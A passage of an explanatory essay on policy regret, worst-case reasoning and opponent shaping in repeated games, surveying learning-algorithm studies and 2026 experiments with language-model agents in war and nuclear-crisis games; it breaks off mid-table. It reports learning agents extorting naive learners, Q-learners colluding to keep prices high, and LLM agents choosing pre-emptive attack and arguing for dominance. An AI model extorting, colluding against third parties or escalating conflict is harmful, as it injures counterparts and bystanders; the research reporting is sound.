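Learning theorists count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many algorithms achieve this for external regret against any adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can achieve it for policy regret against every adversary.

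Their proof needs only one simple adversary. Every player has some first action that it takes with probability above zero, and the adversary picks one such action in advance. If the player opens with that action, the adversary imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does; otherwise, it never imposes any loss. The player can discover its mistake in the second round but can't repair it. Its external regret is still zero, because no later action would have helped.

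The arming game has two counterparts of this kind, both benign in the first round. The resentful counterpart then stays hostile for ever if the agent armed in that round, and benign for ever if it did not. The opportunist does the reverse, treating restraint in the first round as permanent proof of weakness. An agent that opens by arming ends up 3 points a round worse off against the resentful counterpart than if it had always restrained itself. An agent that opens with restraint ends up 2 points a round worse off against the opportunist than if it had always armed. Even if the agent randomises its first move at the best odds, two to one in favour of restraint, it still loses an average of about 1 point a round against whichever counterpart it meets.

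An adversary can also exploit a learner's own algorithm. The popular algorithm Exp3 adjusts the probability of each action according to past losses. An adversary that mimics Exp3 can set each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it. Exp3 then drifts towards equal probabilities and keeps losing at a steady rate, although a player that stuck to any one action would have lost little.

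Arora, Dekel and Tewari also give a positive result for adversaries that react only to the player's last m actions. The player divides the game into batches longer than m rounds, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives the learning algorithm only the batch's average result. The adversary's reaction to earlier batches can distort only the first m rounds of each batch. After that, the player sees how the adversary treats someone who consistently takes the same action.

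The copier, which repeats the agent's previous move, shows why batching works. Suppose an agent alternates between restraint and arming. After the first round, each act of restraint meets an armed copier and earns 0, while each act of arming meets a calm copier and earns 3. The agent would conclude that arming is much better. With batches of ten rounds, a switch to restraint earns 0 once and then 4 nine times, for an average of 3.6. A switch to arming earns 3 once and then 1 nine times, for an average of 1.2. Restraint takes a round to reassure the copier, so an agent that changes course every round never sees the benefit.

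The batches slow learning. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, Exp3's external regret grows roughly with the square root of T, while the batched version's policy regret grows with T to the power of two-thirds. Over a million rounds, leaving constants aside, the regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The agent must also endure a whole batch of attacks each time it tries restraint against a real attacker.

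### Two learners in a game

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that an agent can have low policy regret without having low external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. In the paper's example, a player whose previous two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the previous two actions differed, the player earns 0 whatever it does.

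A player that never changes its action earns 1/2 in every round. It has no policy regret, but its external regret grows by half a point a round, because switching in any single round would have earned 1. A player that alternates between two actions always earns 0. It has no external regret, since any other action would also have earned 0, but its policy regret grows by half a point a round.

Arora and colleagues make the stronger claim that no way of playing can do well by both measures here. That seems too strong for the payoffs they outline. A player that takes each action twice before switching earns 1 and 0 in alternate rounds, so it averages 1/2 and has low regret of both kinds. Still, the two measures rank the steady player and the alternating player in opposite orders.

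They add that the conflict arises when the adversary has no interests of its own. An algorithm is stable if its choices depend little on the other side's last m moves. When two players in a repeated game pursue their own payoffs using stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. The proof bounds policy regret by external regret plus a term for how strongly the counterpart reacts to those recent moves. Exp3 and several other standard algorithms are stable.

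This result is useful to an agent that faces a slow learner, but it largely excludes the response that makes reassurance worthwhile. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) object in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that the opponents the result covers are insensitive to recent history. The result does not cover tit-for-tat, because a single defection completely changes that strategy's next move.

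Low policy regret in this sense doesn't rule out an arms race either. Arora and colleagues use the term "policy equilibria" for the outcomes that players without policy regret can settle into, and they prove that these include every outcome that players without external regret can settle into. If both sides face the payoffs of the arming game, mutual arming is one such outcome, since neither gains by disarming alone.

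### Consistent counterparts

Real relationships involve more than two actions and many situations. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games, which move from state to state as both sides act. The learner plays many episodes. In each one, it follows a policy, a plan of what to do in every state, and the adversary chooses its own policy in response to the learner's current and past policies.

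Low policy regret is again impossible against an adversary that never forgets, but limiting the adversary to a short memory no longer solves the problem. If the adversary can change how it responds from one episode to the next, the learner may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the game, even if the adversary ignores the learner entirely.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the adversary responds only to the learner's recent policies and always by the same rule. The learner may still have to try almost every policy, because the adversary's response to one may give no information about its response to another. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰.

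Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem by assuming a consistent adversary. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same conduct in a given state at a given step, a consistent adversary responds to both in the same way there. In the example with 10³⁰ policies, if the adversary reacts only to the current policy, the learner has just 200 responses to learn, one for each combination of state, step and action. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give algorithms whose policy regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. For adversaries with longer memories, the learner has to know an upper limit on the memory and repeat each trial policy until the adversary has forgotten the previous one, much as in the batches.

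Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider consistency natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests, since an arbitrary response would gain it nothing. But like rectangularity, the assumption separates trade from the border, so it excludes some familiar kinds of reassurance. A country that hopes to calm its neighbour's army by being generous in trade talks, for example, is relying on the neighbour to be inconsistent. A counterpart that plans ahead may also be inconsistent, because its best move now can depend on what the agent will do later elsewhere. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow for approximate consistency, but regret then grows steadily with the size of the departures from consistency.

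Their framework also contains minimax as a special case. Suppose the adversary answers every policy with the reply that hurts the learner most. The best fixed policy, counting the adversary's replies, is then the minimax policy, so a learner with low policy regret ends up earning what minimax play would earn. If the adversary instead serves its own interests, the benchmark is the most the learner could earn by committing to a policy first and letting the adversary adapt. The same learning goal therefore leads to worst-case play against an enemy and more profitable play against a counterpart with other aims.

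### Repeated policy regret

Policy regret as defined so far compares the agent only with players that repeat one action for ever. Tit-for-tat isn't such a player, and neither is anyone who offers restraint and withdraws it after an attack. Liu and colleagues widen the comparison to strategies that respond to the history of play. Let J(π, σ) be the agent's expected total payoff when it follows strategy π and the counterpart follows strategy σ. In terms of payoffs, repeated policy regret is

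$$\max_{\hat\pi \in C} J(\hat\pi,\sigma) - J(\pi,\sigma)$$

where C is the set of strategies allowed in the comparison. The calculation holds the counterpart's way of responding constant, but its moves change with the history that the alternative strategy would have produced.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 0.6 a round for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. If both players keep their external regret low, their play must converge to mutual defection, which gives them 0.2 each. Two players who both use tit-for-tat get 0.6 each. Yet each has an external regret of 0.4 in every round, because external regret compares their 0.6 with the 1 that a defector would earn if the other player kept cooperating regardless.

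Repeated policy regret counts the counterpart's retaliation. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then cooperates gets 1 and then 0, while cooperating in both rounds would have earned 1.2. Defecting raises the player's total only in the last round, when the counterpart can't respond, so the regret is 0.4 for the whole game rather than per round. By this measure, tit-for-tat is close to the best possible reply to itself.

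They also ran an experiment with the Stag Hunt, where the hunters can settle on hunting stag together (a payoff of 1 each) or hunting hare (0.5 each). Both players used an algorithm that reduces a simplified version of the new regret, calculated for a change of strategy in one round at a time. They ran 10,000 trials from random starting strategies, with 100,000 steps in each trial and memories of one, two or three rounds. They report that the players reached the stag equilibrium more often, but they show only a graph of average payoffs, not the share of trials that ended there. Since both players used the same algorithm, the experiment also does not test how such a learner would do against a player using a different one.

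Repeated policy regret faces the same barrier as the other versions, even when the opponent has a very short memory. Liu and colleagues construct an opponent for a prisoner's dilemma with two extra opening moves. In the second round, the opponent copies the agent's first action if it opened with one of these moves, and does the opposite if it opened with the other. It then repeats that second-round action forever. It chooses its opening move according to what the agent is more likely to do first, so that it has at least a 50% chance of defecting from the second round on. The agent earns at most 2.5 a round on average, whereas the right first move followed by steady play would have earned at least 3.

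This opponent only needs to look back one round, because its own last move records its decision. The batch method of Arora, Dekel and Tewari fails against it because the method relies on the agent's old actions ceasing to matter after m rounds, and here one old action matters forever. Similarly, a government with no memory of how a feud began can keep it going by continuing last year's policy.

To make learning possible, Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of past events fades quickly. For two players, the learning guarantee behind the Stag Hunt algorithm requires that no difference in history changes the probability of any of the counterpart's actions by more than a factor of 8/7. If the counterpart's two actions in the arming game are benign and hostile, restraint could reduce the probability of hostility by at most about 7 percentage points. The spiral example, in which restraint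 reduces it from 0.8 to 0.1, and strict tit-for-tat both far exceed this limit.

Another of their algorithms allows stronger responses, as long as the counterpart changes its strategy slowly and keeps some chance of taking each action whatever has happened. A tit-for-tat player that occasionally moves at random would qualify. The agent can recover from any mistake against such a player, because the random moves mean it will sooner or later cooperate again.

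### The strongest argument for the worst-case agent

These results are the best formal defence of the worst-case agent. To count the counterpart's response, an agent has to know or learn it. Learning can fail against a counterpart that holds grudges, changes its rule or responds inconsistently, and the agent may be unable to tell beforehand whether it faces such a counterpart. The security level doesn't depend on how the counterpart responds, so an agent that always arms gets at least 1 a round against the copier, the attacker, the resentful counterpart and the opportunist.

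The impossibility results apply to every agent, including one that always arms. Against the copier, that agent's policy regret grows by 3 points every round. Always arming guarantees a minimum payoff but not low regret, and an agent that takes more risks can guarantee almost the same minimum.

Suppose the arming game lasts 1,000 rounds. Always arming guarantees 1,000 points. Another agent arms only when its running total is more than 19 points behind a pace of one point per round, and otherwise restrains itself. An attack during restraint sets it back by one point, and arming never sets it back, so it finishes with at least 980 points against any counterpart. This guarantee is 2% lower, but the agent can find out whether restraint works. Against the copier, it earns 4,000 points, while always arming earns 1,002.

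It still gets only 980 points against the opportunist, when constant arming would have earned 3,000. No rule can avoid every loss of this kind. The agent also has to survive up to twenty or so attacks while unarmed. If a single attack would destroy it, as a missed meal would kill Jervis's starving hunter, it can't risk even one trial. It then has good reason to arm unless it can justify a cap on hostility from other evidence, such as how the counterpart has treated others who showed restraint.

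## Experiments with learning algorithms

An agent that always arms gets no evidence of how its counterpart would respond to restraint. If the counterpart reacts to the agent's conduct, arming also makes it more hostile, so the agent's belief that the counterpart is hostile can start out false and become true. Researchers have built learning programs that fall into similar traps, and others that escape them by predicting how the other side will learn.

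### How arming produces hostility

This example returns to the arming game, with a counterpart that starts with a 0.10 probability of being hostile. After each round, this probability moves 30% of the way towards 1 if the agent armed, or 30% of the way towards 0 if it restrained itself. The table shows what happens when the agent always arms. The last two columns give the expected payoff of each action in the next round, based on the probability of hostility reached by then.

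| Rounds of arming so far | Probability of hostility | Restraint next round | Arming next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.10 | 3.60 | 2.80 |
| **1** | 0.37 | 2.52 | 2.26 |
| **2** | 0.56 | 1.76 | 1.88 |
| **3** | 0.69 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| **4** | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| **5** | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.30 |

At first, restraint is the better choice even for an agent that considers only the next round. After two rounds of arming, hostility is above 0.5. Arming is then the better choice even for an agent that weighs outcomes by probability but takes the current hostility as given, so the arming that pessimism started can continue without it.

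An agent that takes the counterpart's response into account can still recover. Suppose it switches to restraint after the fifth round. In its first round of restraint, it expects a payoff of 0.61, compared with 1.30 from arming. In the second, it expects 1.62, compared with 1.21. By the end of the third, its expected total is 4.57, compared with 3.66 if it had kept arming. If it continues with restraint, its payoff approaches 4 a round, while the payoff from permanent arming approaches 1.

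The agent that keeps arming sees none of this. It can expect to meet hostility two or three times in its first five rounds, and fourteen or fifteen times in the next fifteen. Its record soon looks much like that of an agent facing a committed attacker. Hostility rose after the arming began, which is a clue that the arming provoked it, but the same pattern would appear if the counterpart had planned to attack all along and was waiting for an opportunity.

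The agent's belief that the counterpart is hostile is mostly false at the start, but the agent makes it true by arming. The agent also believes that the counterpart would be just as hostile if the agent showed restraint. That belief is false throughout, but the agent never tests it.

More careful observation can't correct a belief that has become true. The agent can correct a belief it has never tested by trying restraint, but it has to do so for more than one round. After five rounds of arming, a single round of restraint would meet hostility 85% of the time, and the agent would probably take this as confirmation of its belief.

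Short trials can also lead an agent to credit the wrong action, as happened with the agent that alternated between restraint and arming against the copier. Suppose an agent tries a single round of restraint when its counterpart is almost certain to be hostile. The agent loses 1 point in that round but gains a total of 2 points over the armed rounds that follow, because the counterpart is calmer for a while. However, the agent records a 0 for restraint and attributes the gains to arming.

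An experiment to isolate the effect of assuming fixed hostility would need two agents that differ only in that assumption. Each would play against a counterpart whose aims depend on the agent's conduct and, as a control, against one whose aims do not. The best-known experiments with learning algorithms vary something slightly different, such as the entire learning method or the agent's assumptions about its opponent's knowledge.

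### Starting values that rule out a trial

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies something close to a belief that an agent never tests. After each action, Q-learning updates only the entry for that action in its table of estimates. In the paper, two copies of one Q-learner play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They remember the previous round, and they begin by defecting whatever happened in it.

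While both players defect, the only table entry that changes is the value of defecting after mutual defection. It converges to r/(1 − γ), the total discounted payoff from permanent mutual defection, where r is the payoff per round and γ is the discount factor. If r is 1 and γ is 0.6, the limit is 2.5.

Suppose the table starts with a value of 2.6 for cooperating after mutual defection. The value of defecting eventually falls below 2.6, and both players try cooperating. If the table starts with 2.4 instead, they never try it. The 2.4 may be far too low, but it never changes because neither player takes the action that would update it.

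After the players first try cooperation, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until their estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls below that of continuing to cooperate. They then settle on the Pavlov strategy, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Bertrand and colleagues prove that this happens if the starting values lie within certain limits. In their simulations, breaking any one of these limits kept the players from reaching Pavlov. The proof also extends to players that sometimes move at random, provided they do so rarely.

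The trial of cooperation succeeds so readily because the players share one Q-table. When one player first cooperates, the other does too, and neither is exploited. The proofs depend on the shared table, although Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which players with separate tables still cooperate most of the time. The pessimism also concerns the value of an action, since a Q-learner doesn't model its counterpart's intentions. The experiment therefore shows how a low estimate can go uncorrected, but it doesn't isolate the effect of assuming that a counterpart's hostility is fixed.

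With optimistic starting values, such a learner would lose only a limited amount against a fixed attacker, because each failed attempt at cooperation would lower its estimate of cooperation's value until it stopped trying.

Cooperation between learners can also harm other people. Bertrand and colleagues studied the problem because pricing programs may learn to keep prices high together. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where such software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

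### Minimax-Q against other algorithms

In 2008, Zawadzki and colleagues ran a much broader test of minimax-Q, the learning algorithm that values each new state as if the opponent would choose the most damaging action there. They built a platform called the MultiAgent Learning Testbed (MALT) and used it to play eleven algorithms against one another and against copies of themselves. The 600 games came from thirteen families, including arms races and price competition. Each of the 72,600 matches lasted 100,000 rounds, and the researchers recorded the last 10,000. They rescaled all payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

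Ordinary Q-learning had the highest average payoff, 0.714, though its lead over a more elaborate algorithm with 0.710 was not significant. Choosing at random earned 0.480. Minimax-Q was not among the best choices against any opponent or in any family of games, and its results were among the closest to those of random play. In each of 10,000 random subsamples of the data, at least one other algorithm earned more than minimax-Q against all eleven opponents.

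More surprisingly, minimax-Q fell short of the security level in 28.9% of its matches, compared with only 1.8% for Q-learning. This level is the one thing that worst-case play is supposed to guarantee. A player that knows the payoffs can guarantee it on average, but minimax-Q has to learn them first.

Zawadzki and colleagues suspect that minimax-Q learned the payoffs badly. A game with ten actions per player has 100 pairs of actions, and the settings gave the algorithm only about 400 random moves to explore them. Minimax-Q did especially badly against itself, and the researchers note that cautious play can interfere with learning payoffs.

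The comparison is weak evidence about the assumption of fixed hostility, because minimax-Q may have lost through wrong payoff estimates, a wrong assumption about its opponents, or both. Q-learning did best without any model of the opponent, whose behaviour it treats as part of a noisy environment. A cleaner experiment would give the minimax player the true payoffs. That player would not fall below its security level on average, and any remaining shortfall would come from its assumption about the opponent.

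The "determined" algorithm, one of the simplest in the comparison, benefited from its opponents' learning. It picks the equilibrium with the highest payoff for itself, always plays its part in that equilibrium, and leaves the others to adapt. It was among the best choices against six of the eleven opponents and in the arms races. The games favoured it, since many had one equilibrium that was best for both players. Where the players prefer different equilibria, two determined players can each hold out for their own and both do badly.

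### Worst-case training in network defence

A company whose network is attacked has little reason to doubt that the intruder is hostile, but it can still overestimate what the intruder knows. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained programs to defend a simulated network of 50 computers against ransomware. The attacker won if it controlled more than 80% of the network, and the defender won if it removed the attacker or held out until a time limit.

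The researchers trained an "optimistic" defender against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and a "pessimistic" defender against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. The attackers were learning too. After 3,000 training games, each defender faced both kinds of attacker and a scripted one that neither defender had met.

The optimistic defender did better on average, although each defender did relatively better in the conditions it had trained for. The pessimistic defender spent 41.85% of its moves restoring computers to their original state, the action with the largest penalty, compared with 33.4% for the optimistic one. The optimistic defender spent more of its moves making computers harder to break into. An attacker with little information did especially well against the defender that had prepared for a fully informed attacker.

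Part of the gap may reflect a failure of training. The pessimistic defender converged on a policy of losing by small margins and stopped exploring policies that might win, and longer training made its results worse. A true minimax defence would, by definition, do as well as possible against the most dangerous attacker, so the study measures how much performance is lost when one particular learning method is used to train for the worst case.

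The worst-case assumption in this study is about what the attacker knows, not what it intends. The attacker is hostile in every game, however restrained the defender is, so the reassurance term is zero. Galinkin and colleagues therefore show that worst-case assumptions can harm a defender even when it is right to assume fixed hostility. They recommend modelling what real attackers are likely to know, which would make a defender less wasteful without making it more trusting.

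### Anticipating how the other side learns

Reassurance is not possible when defending a network, but it is in many other interactions. An agent can offer it only if it can work out how its conduct affects what the other side learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this, called LOLA. It became the starting point for research on opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence how another agent learns.

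Let θ¹ and θ² be the sets of numbers that define the two players' policies, and let V¹ and V² be the players' expected long-run payoffs. A naive learner adjusts its own numbers in whatever direction raises its payoff, given the other player's current policy:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction, and δ sets the size of the step.

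A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is about to take a naive step of its own:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

where η sets the size of that step. The other player's payoff depends on θ¹, so its step does too. The LOLA agent differentiates through this step. It calculates how a small change in its own policy would alter what the other player learns, and how that would in turn alter its own payoff. The calculation adds a second term to the naive update:

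$$\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The factor in brackets measures what a change in the other player's policy is worth to the agent. The rest measures how the agent's policy affects the direction of the other player's learning. The reassurance term in the arming game also multiplies the change in the counterpart by the value of that change to the agent.

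Foerster and colleagues tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3.

If the players had no memory, LOLA's extra term would be zero in this game. Defecting would leave the other player exactly one point better off each round whatever the agent did, so the agent could not affect the direction of the other player's learning. But in the experiment, each player can respond to the moves of the previous round, so if the agent plays tit-for-tat, the other player scores higher by learning to cooperate.

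These are the average payoffs per round at the end of training:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner and naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| **LOLA and naive learner** | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA and LOLA** | −1.04 | −1.04 |

In another set of fifty training runs for each kind of pair, LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and naive pairs −1.98. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with about 21% for the naive learners.

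This experiment comes closest to isolating what minimax planning omits, because the two kinds of learner differ only in the term for the other player's response. But the naive learner assumes the other player is static, not hostile. It is like the agent in the arming game that weighs outcomes by probability and takes the current hostility as given. Two naive learners end up in mutual defection although neither assumes malice, so the experiment tests the effect of treating the other player as fixed but not the effect of assuming it is hostile.

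LOLA also needs the other player's payoffs, which a minimax agent can do without, and in its basic form it has direct access to the other player's policy. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without that access in a game where two players, red and blue, collect red and blue coins. A player gains a point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. With access to each other's policies, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the policies from behaviour, this fell to about 60%. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

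In a zero-sum game, the same method led to minimax play. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The minimax strategy is to choose each side half the time. In the version with exact gradients, LOLA agents learned this strategy with a probability of 98.8%, while naive learners never settled on it. Foerster and colleagues suggest as one explanation that a LOLA agent anticipates how the other player would learn to punish any departure from even odds.

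### Learning from a series of games

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found a way to shape another learner without differentiating through its update or accessing its policy. They treat a long series of games as a single task. Between games, the other player updates its policy based on the game just played. The shaping agent remembers the whole series, and its training credits each action with rewards from later games as well as the current one.

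If restraint in an early game teaches the other player to cooperate, the shaping agent credits the rewards of that cooperation to the restraint. This avoids the mistake of the agent in the arming game, which attributed the gains from restraint to arming. The shaping agent does not need a formula for how the other player learns, because the effects appear in the later games.

But the credit has to be in the right proportion. A learner usually updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100, a single action shifts the update only slightly, but the update changes how the learner plays in all 100 games that follow. Meulemans and colleagues count the later rewards across the whole batch. Agents they trained with two other methods, which give too much weight to the current game, ended up defecting against each other.

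With Meulemans and colleagues' own method, learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another in a group that also contained naive learners, but remained stuck in mutual defection when the group contained only learning-aware agents. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent needs to watch others learn in order to discover that its own conduct affects them. When every other player is a learning-aware agent that does not update between games, the agent has no such learning to observe.

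Another experiment applied the method to a game with longer sequences of actions. Two players pick apples, which grow faster when the nearby river is clean. Each player would prefer the other to do the cleaning, and each can "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by earlier methods.

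Researchers have since applied opponent shaping to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) draws on LOLA and on later shaping methods that do not need a formula for the other player's learning.

### Extortion

An agent that can teach others to cooperate can also teach them to accept a bad deal. Meulemans and colleagues found that their learning-aware agents extorted naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, which means they made it worthwhile for the learners to cooperate but kept most of the gains.

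In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. An extortioner could use the following rule, for example:

| What happened in the previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 80% |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 30% |
| **Only the other player cooperated** | 50% |
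| **Both defected** | 0% |

If the other player always defects, both it and the extortioner soon get 0 in every round. If the other player always cooperates, it averages about 0.43 and the extortioner about 1.29. A learner that follows its own payoff will choose 0.43 over 0, although fair cooperation would have given it 1.

LOLA can have the same effect. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent finished 0.26 points a round ahead. Meulemans and colleagues traced the risk to how far ahead a LOLA agent looks. Agents that anticipated only a few of the other player's learning steps cooperated with each other, but agents that anticipated many tried to extort each other and both did badly. When the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 steps of foresight and paired it with a new naive learner, it extorted that learner.

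Extortion can give way to cooperation when the target can also shape its opponent's learning, which naive learners cannot do. Meulemans and colleagues first let two agents develop extortion strategies against naive learners, then had them play each other. Each agent's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both came to cooperate.

Even so, the naive learners often gained from playing with learning-aware agents. A naive learner averaged −1.54 against LOLA, compared with −1.99 against another naive learner. In the apple game, naive learners did more of the cleaning than the learning-aware agents, but they earned more than when they played alongside agents trained by other methods.

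A minimax agent is immune to extortion. In the prisoner's dilemma it always defects, so no extortioner can teach it to do anything else. But this gives the other player no reason to cooperate, and both get 0. The minimax agent therefore forgoes 0.43 a round against the extortioner in the example, and 1 a round against a tit-for-tat player.

Meulemans and colleagues found that, over a series of games, their agents first reduced the naive learner's rate of defection and then exploited its cooperation towards the end. A minimax agent guards against this kind of counterpart, one that opens peacefully and attacks later. This protection would be worth more if the losses were greater. The naive learner lost only some points when the attack came, but if the attack would have destroyed it, refusing the early cooperation would have been safer.

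## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write more of it. It can play a game that a researcher describes in words and give reasons for each move. Those reasons may show whether it treats the counterpart's hostility as fixed or as something its own conduct could change, which is hard to tell from moves alone. In 2026 two researchers collected such reasons from commercial models in games of war and peace.

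### A repeated security dilemma

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, each playing against copies of itself. In each period, the agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. Otherwise it ends after ten periods, but the agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown. The instructions rank the outcomes from best to worst without assigning them numbers: attacking while the other agent does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

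Chupilkin ran 80 games of this baseline and 80 of each of three variations, 320 in all:

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 52 (65%) | 51 |
| **Public messages allowed** | 34 (42.5%) | 33 |
| **Three agents** | 65 (81.3%) | 59 |
| **Agents know there are ten periods** | 80 (100%) | 60 |

The models differed widely in how often they went to war. Chupilkin reports war rates with each model left out in turn, and these rates imply that, in the baseline, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of its 20 games, Gemini in 18, GPT-5 Mini in 15 and Sonnet in none.

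Their stated reasons also differed. GPT-5 reasoned like a minimax agent, writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff" and calling attack "the maximin, risk-dominant choice". Sonnet counted on its restraint to affect what the counterpart did next. It did nothing in the first period "to signal cooperation and test if we can establish a mutually beneficial pattern".

### Attack as the better move in any case

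GPT-5's stated reasons suggest that worst-case reasoning caused many of these wars. But its attacks alone can't confirm this, because in a single period attacking is better whatever the other agent does. A minimax agent attacks to avoid the worst outcome, but a self-interested agent that expects peace also attacks, because striking a peaceful counterpart brings the best outcome. In the three-agent game, GPT-5 gave both reasons in one sentence. The arming game doesn't have this problem, because restraint is the better reply to a benign counterpart. A self-interested agent therefore arms only if it expects some chance of hostility.

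Language models also seem good at finding moves of this kind. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), every model played closest to equilibrium in games where the best action didn't depend on the opponent's.

Repetition gives a self-interested agent a reason to hold back. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 per period, the payoffs add up, and the counterpart either attacks at once or keeps the peace throughout. In a one-period game, attacking is always better. In a two-period game, lasting restraint is better if the counterpart's probability of attacking at once is below one half. In a ten-period game, the threshold is 0.94. But Chupilkin's instructions to the agents don't specify whether payoffs add up. An agent that attacked in period 1 may have planned for the worst, expected a short game, or treated the payoff as a single prize.

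The version with a known ending is more informative. A self-interested agent attacks in the tenth period because it has no future cooperation to protect. If both agents foresee this, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A minimax agent attacks without this reasoning, because attacking avoids the worst outcome whether or not it knows the length of the game. Sonnet went from no wars to war in all 20 games, so its earlier restraint evidently depended on the value of a continuing peace. GPT-5 went from 19 wars to 20, which fits worst-case planning and several other explanations.

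The study is evidence of worst-case reasoning in language models, but its game could not show whether such reasoning makes a counterpart hostile. An agent still playing in period 5 has seen only restraint from its counterpart, and an agent that is attacked never gets to respond. In 51 of the 52 baseline wars, the attack came before either side had seen the other move.

### Messages that nobody had read

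Chupilkin attributes the lower war rate under public messaging to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes this doubtful. By the study's description, agents could not read each other's messages until after period 1, yet the number of wars that began in period 1 fell from 51 without messaging to 33 with it.

The chance to send reassurance later may have made restraint more attractive at the start. The mention of a public channel may also have led the models to write and play more cooperatively. After a peaceful first period, messages could improve little, since only one of the 29 baseline games still at peace ended in war. One of the 47 games with messages also did.

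Some messages offered reassurance. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period before attacking, so that neither would have to fear a surprise attack. But nearly half of GPT-5's public messages openly argued for dominance or pre-emption, and 18 of its 20 games with messages ended in war.

### Counting reasons

Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private reasoning by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 50.8% of entries were about cooperating over an unknown number of periods, and 27.9% were precautionary or pre-emptive. With three agents, the precautionary share rose to 34.4% and the cooperative share fell to 41.1%.

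These percentages are shares of entries, not games. Each agent writes one entry per period, so two agents that go to war in period 1 write two entries in total, while two that keep the peace for ten periods write twenty. By this count, the baseline must have produced 666 entries. Games that ended in war made up 65% of all games but supplied only 106 entries (16%), and Sonnet alone supplied 400. The baseline shares therefore mostly describe Sonnet, and precautionary reasoning may have been much more common than 27.9% if each game counted equally.

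However, 27.9% comes to about 186 precautionary entries, and the war games had only 106 entries of any kind. At least 80 must therefore have come from peaceful games, in which every agent did nothing in every period. An agent can write about the danger of attack and then accept the risk, so a precautionary entry doesn't identify the agent's decision rule.

Human coders would not necessarily settle the matter. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a category for choosing to avoid the worst outcome even if this lowers expected value. Five of eight differences in how often the study's categories appeared were statistically significant under one annotator's labels, but none were under another's.

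### A simulated nuclear crisis

A spiral can develop only in a game that continues after a hostile act. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used such a game, in which two players each led a fictional nuclear power. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The models chose from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a number between −95 and 1,000. Zero is a return to the starting positions, and 450 is the first actual use of a nuclear weapon.

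A turn has three phases:

- **Reflection.** The model assesses the situation, the opponent's honesty and resolve, and its own ability to judge them.
- **Forecast.** It predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
- **Decision.** It chooses a public signal and an action, which need not match, and explains how the action fits the forecast.

Payne feeds the text from each phase into the next, so the model has to describe its opponent before it chooses what to do. Both sides then act at the same time.

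The forecasts are useful because a minimax calculation doesn't need any. They are the most direct record in either study of what a model expected from its counterpart:

| Model | Average error, in points | Average bias | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 85 | 6 too high | 6% |
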